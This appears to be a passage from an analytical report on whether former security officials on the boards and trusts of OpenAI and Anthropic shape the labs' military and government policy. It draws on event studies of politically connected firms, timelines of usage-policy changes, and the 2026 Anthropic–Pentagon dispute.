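The table appears at first to support the critics. In less than two years, the Trust went from no trustees with a background in government security work to two out of three. Bahl, who ran an aid charity, and Robinson, who ran an effective altruism organization, left in January 2026 as Cuéllar arrived, according to Anthropic (2026).

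But Fontaine probably did not displace someone with a very different outlook. Anthropic had named national security as one of the trustees' fields in 2023, and the founding trustee who best fitted it was Matheny, who had worked on technology and security in the Biden White House before running RAND. Matheny left in December 2023, and if Fontaine had declined, the trustees would quite likely have looked for another security expert. No one in government appointed Fontaine; the trustees who chose him, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, all came from charities.

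Attitudes to outside ties seem to have relaxed since Matheny's departure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that he stepped down to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Fontaine's think tank also works on policy, including AI policy, yet he has kept both positions.

AI safety researchers more plausibly lost a seat. Christiano left in April 2024 for his government job, and the four trustees appointed since then are a think tank head, a judge, an economist and a physicist. None came from AI safety research, though Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are to have expertise. The four appointments look like a move toward people with experience of public institutions in general, with security as one part of that experience.

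If the change in membership had given security agencies more say, the effect might show in the directors the Trust picks. While Bahl and Robinson were trustees, the Trust appointed two technology executives, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Since Fontaine joined, it has appointed Liddell and Narasimhan, neither of whom comes from a security agency.

If the trustees give Cuéllar's former seat to an AI safety researcher, the argument that security people are crowding out others will look weak. If they choose another former defense or intelligence official, three of the five trustees will have a background in government security, enough to pick directors under a simple majority rule.

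### Suppose an agency wants a model first

These routes could matter if, for example, OpenAI built a model that finds software flaws much faster than people can repair them, and an intelligence agency wanted to use it for 90 days before the public got it. OpenAI's board would then have to decide whether to delay the release.

The government already has a milder, voluntary arrangement of this kind. Under the June executive order, it asks developers for up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before they give it to other trusted partners, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* explains. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* adds that the government can help choose those partners. The agency in the imagined case is therefore asking for 60 days more than the order provides.

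| Route | What would happen | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The agency contacts Nakasone, and he argues for 90 days | Messages or call records, if a court or Congress obtains them |
| Shared outlook | He favors a delay before anyone asks him | Speeches or articles in which he takes the same view |
| Description of threats | The board hears a lot about foreign hackers and little about the costs of waiting | Board papers, or a public explanation that refers to undisclosed intelligence |
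| Staff anticipation | Executives propose the delay themselves, and the board never considers a prompt release | Early drafts, or accounts from former employees |
| A seat someone else could have had | The board votes for a delay that a different director would have helped to defeat | A close vote, if OpenAI ever published one |

Whichever route the state's preferences took, the public would see the same thing, a late release. An ordinary safety decision would look the same, because the SSC might want software makers to fix the worst flaws first. The access claim also predicts a late release, since executives might gladly delay one by two months to gain the agency's goodwill.

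The most useful clue would be who else got the model early. Only the companies and volunteers who maintain the flawed software can repair it, so a board worried about safety would want them to have the model, or at least its findings, during the 90 days. If the agency had the model to itself and told nobody what it found, safety would be a poor explanation, and the agency would more likely be collecting flaws to use against foreign systems.

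Nakasone might also go against the NSA by arguing that hospitals and banks need the flaws repaired more than spies need to use them. That view is as much a part of the agency's tradition as the opposite one. Or the White House might want a quick release to stay ahead of China while the agency wanted more time. If Nakasone then voted to wait, he would be defying the president but still voting as the agency preferred. A newspaper that reported only the defiance would make him look more independent of the state than he was.

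Most of the evidence in the table would stay private without a lawsuit like Musk's. Government records may not help much either. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to the administration, raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings about frontier models.

Comparing labs would be more practical. Google is not known to have a director like Nakasone, so if it received the same request and waited just as long as OpenAI, the government's general leverage would explain both delays. If only OpenAI waited, Nakasone would be one possible reason, along with the company's contracts. The request to pause codebreaking work could have allowed this comparison, but VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

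## What do studies of other companies show?

Frontier labs are too few for a useful statistical comparison, and their boards deliberate in private. But economists have studied hundreds of other companies with former politicians and officials on their boards, and most have found that the companies benefit. They win more government contracts, and their share prices tend to rise a little when such a person joins, which supports the access claim. Far fewer studies test whether the companies then do more of what the government wants, as the influence claim predicts. The most direct test used job advertisements and found a small shift toward the president's policy.

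### Share prices after the 2000 election

*Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2009) recorded the political backgrounds of directors at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, then sorted the companies by whether they had ties to Republicans or Democrats.

Successful companies attract famous directors more easily, so higher profits at connected companies would not show that the connections helped. The 2000 presidential election allowed a better test, because companies had already chosen their directors and the race was too close for investors to know who would win. *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?* (Janssen, 2014) reports that after George W. Bush won, companies with Republican ties rose in value by about 3 percent and those with Democratic ties fell by nearly 3 percent.

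Those percentages are abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share price's movement that the market as a whole does not explain. Researchers calculate them in an event study, which usually has four steps:

1. Estimate how the company's shares moved with the market before the event. The model is R = α + βRₘ + ε, where R is the daily return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the return on the market and ε is whatever the market does not explain.
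2. Use α, β and the market's actual return on the day of the event to predict the return on the shares.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Average the abnormal returns from many events, so that unrelated news about single companies mostly cancels out.

Goldman and colleagues also used this method on nominations. When a company nominated a politically connected director, its shares had an average abnormal return of 0.69 percent over two days. For example, if a $10 billion company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises by 1 percent over the two days, the model predicts a rise of 1.2 percent. If the shares rise by 1.89 percent, the abnormal return is 0.69 percent, or $69 million.

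The nomination result has a good built-in check. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) points out that the same companies saw no such gain when they nominated comparable people without political connections. The election result is harder to interpret. An oil company may well have more Republicans on its board than a film studio, and it would probably gain from a Republican president whoever its directors were. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it.

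Other studies of share prices have found mixed results. Luechinger and Moser cite research showing that the shares of companies with ties to Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, did not react to important news about him, including news about his health. They also cite a study showing that the shares of companies with ties to Timothy Geithner rose strongly when he was selected as Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis.

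Janssen repeated the election test on 160 German companies after the close election of 2005 and found that political connections had little effect. That election was a poor test because the two largest parties ended up governing together and neither clearly lost. But Janssen also suggests that connections had little effect because nearly all the politicians sat on supervisory boards, which advise and oversee a company but do not run it. If this is right, connections through a weaker post, such as a seat on Anthropic's advisory council, are worth less to a company.

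Janssen also describes a German study that found that connected companies outperformed others in 2006. The advantage disappeared in 2007, when members of parliament had to start disclosing their outside income. This is only one change in one year, but it suggests that some of a connection's value depends on the public not knowing about it.

### Who wins government contracts?

Contracts are a more direct measure of what a company gets from the government. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) uses the 1994 election, when Republicans took both houses of Congress from the Democrats. Companies whose boards had ties to the winning party then received many more contracts, and those with ties to the losing party received fewer. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for industry and several other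 characteristics.

This is probably the best evidence for the access claim, because the companies' fortunes changed when their directors' friends gained or lost power. It also gives labs a reason to recruit from both parties. But a new Congress changes what the government buys as well as whom it listens to. A company with Republican directors might have been making things Republicans wanted to buy more of, and a broad industry label might not capture this.

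A more recent study had similar results. In *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024), Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov studied government contracts around the world, with particular attention to defense, and found that politically connected companies were more likely to win contracts and won larger ones.

*The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2022) examines a surge in American defense spending. Companies that lobbied received about a third more in defense contracts than those that did not, and the pattern was similar for companies with connected directors. According to the paper's abstract, the extra money went mostly to companies with limited ability to support the Pentagon efficiently, and the effect was strongest where contracts received less scrutiny. Ağca and Igan do not claim to show that the connections caused the extra contracts, but their findings fit poorly with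 the more flattering version of the access claim, in which former officials help a company win work by teaching it to serve the government well.

### People who move between companies and the Pentagon

Luechinger and Moser's own study covers people more like the labs' appointees. They traced 383 people who held or were nominated for Pentagon posts that require Senate confirmation, under six administrations from George H. W. Bush's to Barack Obama's. Driscoll and Shanahan later held such posts. Nakasone is a slightly worse match because he was a career officer rather than a political appointee.

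The researchers looked for announcements that one of these people was moving between a listed company and the Pentagon. They counted directors, advisory board members, executives and other employees. After dropping announcements that coincided with other important company news, such as earnings, they had 85 moves in each direction.

| Event | Cases | Average abnormal return on the day | Over two days |
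|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the company gets a Pentagon post | 85 | +0.82% | +0.84% |
| The same, when investors did not largely expect it | 39 | +1.20% | +1.40% |
| A nominee withdraws, or a nominee or appointee dies | 13 | −0.52% | −0.93% |
| A former Pentagon appointee joins the company | 85 | +0.79% | +1.05% |

The finding that a company's shares rise when its own people enter government is fairly solid. The effect vanished when the researchers tested false announcement dates weeks or months earlier, as it should. The published version, *The value of the revolving door* (2014), also ruled out other factors that commonly predict share returns. Shares fell after withdrawals and deaths, as expected, but with 13 cases the fall could easily be chance.

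The gain when a company hires a former appointee is more relevant to this topic, but the evidence for it is weaker. Suppose a company's shares typically stray 4 percent from the model's prediction on a given day. Averaging 85 cases cuts that noise to 4 ÷ √85, or about 0.43 percent. An average gain of 0.79 percent would then be only 1.8 times the noise, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Luechinger and Moser describe their result similarly. It also weakened when they removed the most extreme cases, so a few companies may account for much of it.

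The gain was larger when the appointee joined a board, at 1.29 percent over two days. Former holders of the top Pentagon posts did not bring larger gains than less senior appointees, which is a little surprising if companies hire these people for their fame.

Applying these percentages to a very large company would be a mistake. At a company worth $1 trillion, 0.79 percent would be $7.9 billion, or about 40 times the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract. No director's contacts are likely to be worth that much. Luechinger and Moser found weak evidence that such hires matter more to smaller companies.

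They also write that it is hard to think of reasons for the gains other than conflicts of interest. That seems too strong for people hired from the Pentagon. The researchers themselves mention that former appointees can teach a company how the department works, and a company could profit from that knowledge without anyone in government doing it a favor.

Share prices cannot settle which of the two claims is true. If a new director changes a company's decisions in the government's favor, its shares could fall because investors expect it to put the government's wishes ahead of profit, or rise because doing what the Pentagon wants may help it sell more to the Pentagon. A rise therefore does not rule out the influence claim.

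*Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, a newer paper by Koch, Luechinger and Moser, improves the method by accounting for what investors expected before an appointment. Investors often guess an appointment in advance, so the change in share price when it becomes official reflects only part of its value. If a prediction market had put the chance at 60 percent, and the shares rose by 0.5 percent on the announcement, the full value of the appointment would be 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25 percent. The paper covers executives and directors who joined Joe Biden's cabinet or Donald Trump's first-term cabinet. After nominations, shares in the nominees' companies rose strongly, and shares in the runners-up's companies fell modestly. These results make it more believable that investors value a connection in government, but the paper doesn't cover people who leave government for a company.

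### How many officials make the move?

In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 1,718 of the 100,660 senior and acquisition officials who had left the Defense Department from 2014 through 2019 worked for one of 14 large contractors in 2019. (Acquisition officials manage the department's purchases.) According to Military.com's *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021), only 102 of the 1,718 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians.

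That is about 1.7 percent of the senior and acquisition officials who left. The share was higher among everyone else who left the department, about 2.5 percent, presumably because the contractors employ many veterans in ordinary technical jobs. GAO counted a large number of moves in absolute terms, but most had little to do with well-known people joining boards.

It is also hard to say whether the numbers are growing. *Brass Parachutes*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites an earlier GAO survey that found 2,435 such officials at 52 contractors in 2006. The later count of 1,718 covered far fewer companies, so the lower total does not show a decline.

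The results are very different for the most senior officers. *March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) covers the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023. Of these, 26 (81 percent) went to work for the arms industry. Fifteen became directors or advisers at small and medium-sized contractors, about three times as many as went to the ten largest. Nakasone, also a four-star general, retired seven months after the period ended, and a board seat at a technology company was a normal next step for someone of his rank.

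The Quincy Institute, which published the count, is a think tank that Stars and Stripes (2023) described as favoring restraint in the military's role in foreign policy. It also publishes Responsible Statecraft, the magazine that criticized Nakasone's appointment. The brief defines the arms industry broadly, including consultants and financial firms that invest in defense. A few of its figures differ between the summary and the main text. For example, it gives both five and six as the number of officers who joined a top-ten contractor. None of this changes the main finding much, though a narrower definition would give a lower percentage.

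One of the officers, Terrence O'Shaughnessy, has a loose connection to a frontier lab. He had led US Northern Command and, when Hartung and Fisher wrote, was a senior adviser to Elon Musk at SpaceX, which is now the parent of xAI.

Some of their examples count against the influence claim. The Navy wanted to retire several of its Littoral Combat Ships, which had many technical problems and, in the Navy's view, made the fleet less capable. Retired officers who worked for the companies that build and service the ships, or train their crews, sided with their new employers against their old service and helped lead a successful campaign to keep the ships. One of these officers was James Murdoch, a retired rear admiral who had run the ship program before joining Lockheed Martin, one of the main contractors.

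Hartung and Fisher chose their cases to illustrate a problem, so the cases cannot show how often this happens. Murdoch may also have sincerely believed in ships he had spent years working on. But his example shows that former officers do not automatically side with the institution they served, particularly when their employer stands to lose money.

### Do companies start doing what the government wants?

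*Political Directors and the Recruitment of Foreign Workers*, by Sauerwald and Norlander, comes much closer to testing the influence claim. President Trump took office in 2017 promising to make companies hire Americans instead of foreigners on work visas. Congress had not changed the law, so companies could decide how far to go along with him. Sauerwald and Norlander tested whether companies with former politicians or high officials on their boards went further than others.

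The researchers used more than 250 million job advertisements posted from 2015 to 2019 by companies in the S&P 1,500, a broader index than the S&P 500. They trained software to spot wording that limited a job to US workers. Then they paired each company that had a political director with a similar company that had none, and compared how the two groups changed after the inauguration. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any existing gap between the groups that stayed constant.

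About 3 percent of advertisements had the wording before any effect. At companies with political directors, the share rose by 1.2 percentage points more than at the others, to roughly 4.2 percent. The increase was larger at companies that held their annual shareholder meeting in the months just after the election, when the new policy was still uncertain. The main result held when the researchers used different wording, other ways of pairing companies, and comparisons within the same industry.

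The researchers think the political directors acted as experts on political risk and told their colleagues that the safest course was to move toward the new policy. The directors do not seem to have acted out of loyalty to Trump. The researchers controlled for the directors' politics, and they found 56 political directors who had donated to Hillary Clinton and only three who had donated to one of Trump's campaigns.

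If so, the influence claim needs a small revision. A director can move a company toward the government's wishes without sharing them, just by accurately predicting what the government will punish. Nakasone, for example, could advise OpenAI to give way to the Pentagon on some point even though he has criticized the Pentagon in public. The government would get what it wanted, and OpenAI would get the kind of political advice that, according to the access claim, it pays directors like him to provide.

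The study covers job advertisements rather than hiring decisions, and nobody recorded what the directors said in board meetings. Government contracts could also explain the result. Companies with connected boards tend to win more of them, as Goldman and colleagues found, and some national security jobs are legally open only to certain workers. A company that won more of this work after 2017 would have had to add the wording whatever its directors advised. The comparison within industries makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

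Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. Sauerwald and Norlander report that a board committee responsible for personnel weakened the effect of political directors, but their estimates imply that it reversed the effect. Among companies with such a committee, those with political directors were 2.9 points below those without, a very large difference when only 3 percent of advertisements had the wording to begin with. A weaker effect is still plausible, since a board with its own experts should depend less on one director's view of Washington.

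Research on France, which Luechinger and Moser mention briefly, found that companies whose chief executives had political connections could face higher labor costs. This is compatible with a bargain in which companies please politicians by keeping more workers than they need, and it suggests that connections can hurt a company as well as help it.

All of these studies have trouble separating the effect of a director from the effect of whatever led the company to appoint them. *Boardroom Politics under Rising Populism* (2026) examined when Spanish listed companies appointed former politicians between 1990 and 2023. Companies whose financial results were above or below their targets were generally less likely to do so, but this changed as far-left populism grew, which in Spain has meant more support for state intervention in business. Companies seem to appoint political directors partly because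 they expect more trouble from the state. Such a company might make concessions even without the new director, and a researcher could wrongly credit the director for them.

The same problem applies to the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic made their appointments while the government was becoming both a larger customer and a greater threat to them, so a later concession could have the same cause as the appointment.

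None of these studies examines former generals or intelligence chiefs on company boards separately. Most group them with senators, governors and party officials, whose main skill is politics. A former NSA director probably knows less about Congress than a former senator, but more about matters that other board members cannot check for themselves.

### Why defense contractors may be a poor guide to frontier labs

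Large defense contractors earn much of their income by building what the Pentagon asks for. A retired general has little room to bring the Pentagon's preferences into such a company, because its contracts already spell them out in great detail. If retired officials did influence contractors in this way, the effect would be hard to see in the data.

The gain that researchers have measured best is winning more contracts. That matters less to the labs than to Lockheed Martin, which depends much more on defense work. The contract studies also leave out favorable decisions on chips and regulation, which a lab may want more than contracts.

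The government mostly wants contractors to deliver working weapons on time and at a reasonable price, but it has asked AI labs for early access to models and a pause in research on codebreaking. Such requests can conflict with a lab's plans for its other customers, so a director who favored the government would have more decisions to change at a lab than at a contractor.

Luechinger and Moser's sample is somewhat more relevant because it is not limited to weapons makers. But event studies need listed shares, and OpenAI was privately held when Nakasone joined its board. Anthropic's shares began trading only after it had formed its council and Fontaine had joined the Trust. Researchers could measure how investors react the next time Anthropic gives a former official a post, but they would learn very little from a single event. If the shares typically deviate from their expected return by 4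 percent a day, a gain of 0.79 percent would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

Share prices would also fail to reflect much of what matters at these two companies, since both have purposes besides profit. If a former official persuaded either company to delay a dangerous model, the company's value might fall even though it had done what it was set up to do.

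## Did lab policy on military work change after the appointments?

Both labs had opened up to military or intelligence work before making these appointments. OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use five months before Nakasone joined its board. Anthropic made exceptions for intelligence agencies, formed a partnership with Palantir and won a Pentagon contract before it announced its advisory council. So the appointments can't explain why the labs changed their approach to this work. Nakasone could still have affected how fast or how far OpenAI went after June 2024, but there is no public account of what he did.

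The appointments are in bold.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Pentagon tests OpenAI's models through Microsoft; Will Hurd leaves the board | |
| January 10, 2024 | Ends its ban on "military and warfare" | |
| June 2024 | **Nakasone joins the board (June 13)** | Makes exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies |
| August 2024 | Microsoft and Palantir offer GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies | |
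| November 2024 | | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon |
| December 4, 2024 | Partnership with Anduril | |
| June 2025 | Pentagon contract (June 16) | Announces Claude Gov; **Fontaine joins the Trust** |
| July 14, 2025 | | Pentagon contract |
| August 27, 2025 | | **Advisory council** |

### How OpenAI's ban ended

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the second phrase when it rewrote the policies. The new version still prohibited using the service to harm people or develop weapons.

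OpenAI first said it had wanted a clearer, more readable policy. It then said it also wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. DARPA had announced a cybersecurity contest in August 2023 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as partners.

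The Pentagon was also reportedly using OpenAI's models before the ban ended. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with a version supplied by Microsoft as early as 2023.

OpenAI's board had no former military or intelligence official when the policy changed. Its three members were Bret Taylor, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Hurd, the former CIA officer, had left about six months earlier, while the ban was still in force. Nakasone was still running the NSA and retired about three weeks after the change.

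Companies usually talk with a future director for weeks or months before announcing the appointment, and the director can influence them during that time. There is no evidence, however, that OpenAI and Nakasone had begun such talks before the January change, when he still led the NSA. He could also have urged OpenAI to drop the ban as part of his government job, but that would be pressure from a serving official, unrelated to a board seat.

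Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, publicly defended the new policy that January. She had worked on the National Security Council staff under Barack Obama. If anyone's government background mattered to the decision, it was more likely hers than Nakasone's.

### OpenAI's deals after Nakasone joined

The timing makes it more plausible that Nakasone influenced what OpenAI did next. By October 2024 the company was actively seeking military customers, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). It had formed a partnership with Carahsoft, which helps government agencies buy technology, and had hired Palantir's former chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. In August, Microsoft and Palantir had begun a joint effort to offer AI services, including GPT-4, in classified settings.

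The Anduril partnership went much further than cybersecurity. On December 4, 2024, the companies announced a plan to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's military hardware and its Lattice software to protect American and allied forces from drones (ASDNews, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, 2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) added that the project would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats.

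OpenAI's old policy would have forbidden this work. Its newer rule against developing weapons might have forbidden it too, depending on whether a system for shooting down drones counts as a weapon. Some employees objected, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* describes internal messages in which employees asked how OpenAI would stop the technology from being used against manned aircraft.

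OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon followed on June 16, 2025. The company's announcement (OpenAI, 2025) gave examples such as improving health care for service members and supporting cyber defense, and said that every use must comply with its policies. The announcement understated the contract's military purpose, which is clearer in the Pentagon's notice. According to that notice, reproduced by the government contracts database HigherGov, OpenAI will build prototypes for national security challenges in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

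The guaranteed payment was small. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million of the possible $200 million at the start.

Nakasone very likely approved of OpenAI's general move toward military work. He said in March 2026 that the country needed all its large language model companies "to be partnering with our government", according to Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk:" Ex-NSA, OpenAI board member* (2026). But OpenAI's executives had chosen this direction before he arrived, so their later deals don't show whether his support had any effect.

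### Anthropic changed its rules before it had a council

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its general usage policy for selected government agencies. They could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as detecting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation and on malicious cyber operations. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed a general ban for every customer.

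None of the three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at that time had served or advised the government on security. The same three were still members that November, when Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its models to US defense and intelligence agencies. According to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025), Anduril won a $100 million defense contract weeks later, in December.

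Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in early June 2025, the same week Fontaine became a trustee. Agencies were already using the models, so Anthropic must have started building them well before he joined. Trustees also don't approve products. A simpler explanation for the models' lower refusal rate is that intelligence analysts need models that will read secret documents. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later asked OpenAI for something similar, and that OpenAI says it rejected the request.

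*Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (Axios, July 14, 2025) reported awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and listed OpenAI alongside them. Anthropic announced its advisory council 44 days later.

The gap between the contract and the council is too short to prove much. Anthropic had to recruit eleven prominent people, several of whom sat on other boards, and it may well have approached some of them before it won the contract. Those people could have given informal advice on the bid. But the exceptions of June 2024 came 14 months before the council, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have spent that long setting it up.

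Anthropic also had national security expertise on its staff. *Cracking the Code* (2025), Aspen Security Forum's record of a July 17 panel, lists Tarun Chhabra, a former National Security Council official, as the company's head of national security. The panel took place six weeks before the council launched. Someone in that job would normally be much more involved in a Pentagon contract than a part-time adviser would.

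### Google and Meta loosened their rules too

The record does not show that companies without a former security official in a senior post kept their limits on military work longer than companies with one. We would expect that difference if appointments had caused the change.

| Company | Loosened its limits | Former security official on the board at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No |
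| Anthropic | June 2024 | None known |
| Meta | November 2024 | Yes, Robert Kimmitt, since 2020 |
| Google | February 2025 | None known on the parent company's board |

In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it never ruled out all military work. The promise followed protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition over AI to explain the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

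Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a director with closer Pentagon ties when Google made the promises than when it dropped them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, sat on Alphabet's board in 2018 while also chairing the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. The comparison with Nakasone, a former general, is loose because Schmidt was a businessman. But it shows that having a well-connected director did not stop a company from restricting military work when its employees demanded it.

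Google also sells to government agencies through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, whose advisers get much less attention than Alphabet's directors. A former official among them might have influenced the 2025 decision without outsiders noticing.

Of the four companies, only Meta clearly had a comparable director. Kimmitt, its lead independent director, had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under Ronald Reagan and was a retired major general in the Army Reserve. In November 2024 Meta said that US defense and security agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, whose usage policy otherwise barred military use. The contractors included Anduril and Lockheed Martin, so Meta was working with Anduril a month before OpenAI announced its own partnership with the company.

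Kimmitt's presence doesn't explain Meta's change very well, because he was also on the board in 2023 when Meta adopted the ban for Llama 2. He may have influenced either decision, but something else must have changed in between. One possible trigger was a Reuters report, published days before Meta's announcement, that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an earlier Llama model. It was awkward for an American company to bar the Pentagon from using its models if China's military could use them in practice. Dina Powell McCormick, the other former security official at Meta, joined its board five months after the change.

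### Commercial and political pressure

Four competitors loosened their rules on military work within 13 months, and most of them had no comparable director, which suggests a common cause. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "The rise of the military-technology complex" (2026) groups the same four with Microsoft and xAI as technology companies with defense contracts.

The money available at the time was a fairly weak reason for the labs to pursue military work. Fortune (2024) reported that the Defense Department had awarded about $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or roughly $2 million each. A month later, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but said its relationship with Silicon Valley could become huge. The labs probably wanted a position in a future market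 more than the contracts on offer.

Labs faced political pressure from both parties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta changed their rules under Joe Biden, whose administration directed security agencies to adopt AI faster in an October 2024 memorandum. Google changed its principles two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Officials in both administrations saw AI as a race with China, and a lab that refused to help would have risked losing their goodwill on chips, energy and regulation.

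The common pressures fit the evidence best, but they may also have led to the appointments indirectly, since a company that has decided to sell to the Pentagon has a new reason to recruit people who know it. This explanation fits Anthropic particularly well, given its council's stated tasks. It fits OpenAI less well, because Nakasone's announced role was in cybersecurity and the company was still rebuilding its board after the upheaval of November 2023. Still, lifting the ban probably made it easier to recruit a retired general, who would have looked odd on the board of a company that refused to work with the military.

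Deciding to do military work doesn't always lead a lab to make such an appointment. xAI accepted the same kind of Pentagon contract and, as far as is known, didn't make one. Anthropic's choice therefore seems to reflect its own strategy as well as pressures on the whole industry.

### The contracts gave the Pentagon its own way in

From mid-2025, the Pentagon could tell all four contractors what it wanted without relying on anyone's board. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all set up an exchange of information:

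- The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
- The companies were to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on their models and on coming advances, and forecast the risks.
- Engineers and policy experts from the companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or operation as a game.

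The contracts also describe the hoped-for result as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. As a customer, the Pentagon could shape the models by telling the labs' engineers directly what it needed, so the appointees' influence is less necessary to explain later changes.

The contracts also weaken part of the claim about access. Anthropic already had a formal right to exchange information with the Pentagon when it announced its council, so it did not need eleven advisers to learn what the department wanted. The advisers could still help it deal with the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied governments, which the contract did not cover, and reassure people who doubted its commitment to national security.

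The labs also influenced the government. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. A lab that helps the Pentagon, its customer, write an AI strategy may change the Pentagon's preferences as much as its own.

### What did Nakasone do?

The clearest public record of Nakasone's involvement in OpenAI's military work is his interview of Sam Altman about two months before OpenAI announced the Pentagon contract. The interview took place on April 10, 2025, at a conference on modern conflict, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025). Newsio reported that Altman said there that OpenAI "really want[s] to engage in national security areas". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Won’t Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025) reported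 that he would "never say never" to helping develop a weapons platform but did not expect to do so in the foreseeable future.

The event slightly supports the access claim. Nakasone gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a friendly setting in which to address people who work on defense, at a time when Nakasone himself could not lobby the Pentagon's leaders. A public interview is very unlikely to count as lobbying. Altman had agreed to the Anduril partnership four months before the interview, so it can't have persuaded him to take on military work.

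No public account describes what Nakasone said or did about the Anduril partnership or the Pentagon contract. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its board voted on either deal or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed them. He might have proposed the deals, asked for stricter limits or played no part. Even a recorded vote in favor would be weak evidence of his influence if all the other directors had voted the same way.

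There is equally little public evidence that Anthropic's council changed policy. Anthropic's policy page lists the council among the groups it works with on national security, but no member has publicly described advising on a particular contract or policy change in 2025. The council's first months are the natural period to check for an effect, since Anthropic by then had both a Pentagon contract and an official group of advisers. In the most important later decision on record, Anthropic refused in 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude on classified networks.

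## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the Trump administration tried to exclude the company from government and defense work. The dispute is the clearest test so far of both the influence claim and the access claim, because the government openly demanded something that a lab with eleven security advisers did not want to give.

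As far as outsiders can tell, the advisers neither persuaded Anthropic to give way nor protected it. OpenAI, with Nakasone on its board, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. But labs with no known director of his background accepted similar terms, so the agreement is weak evidence of his influence.

### What the Pentagon wanted

The fullest public account of the negotiations is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

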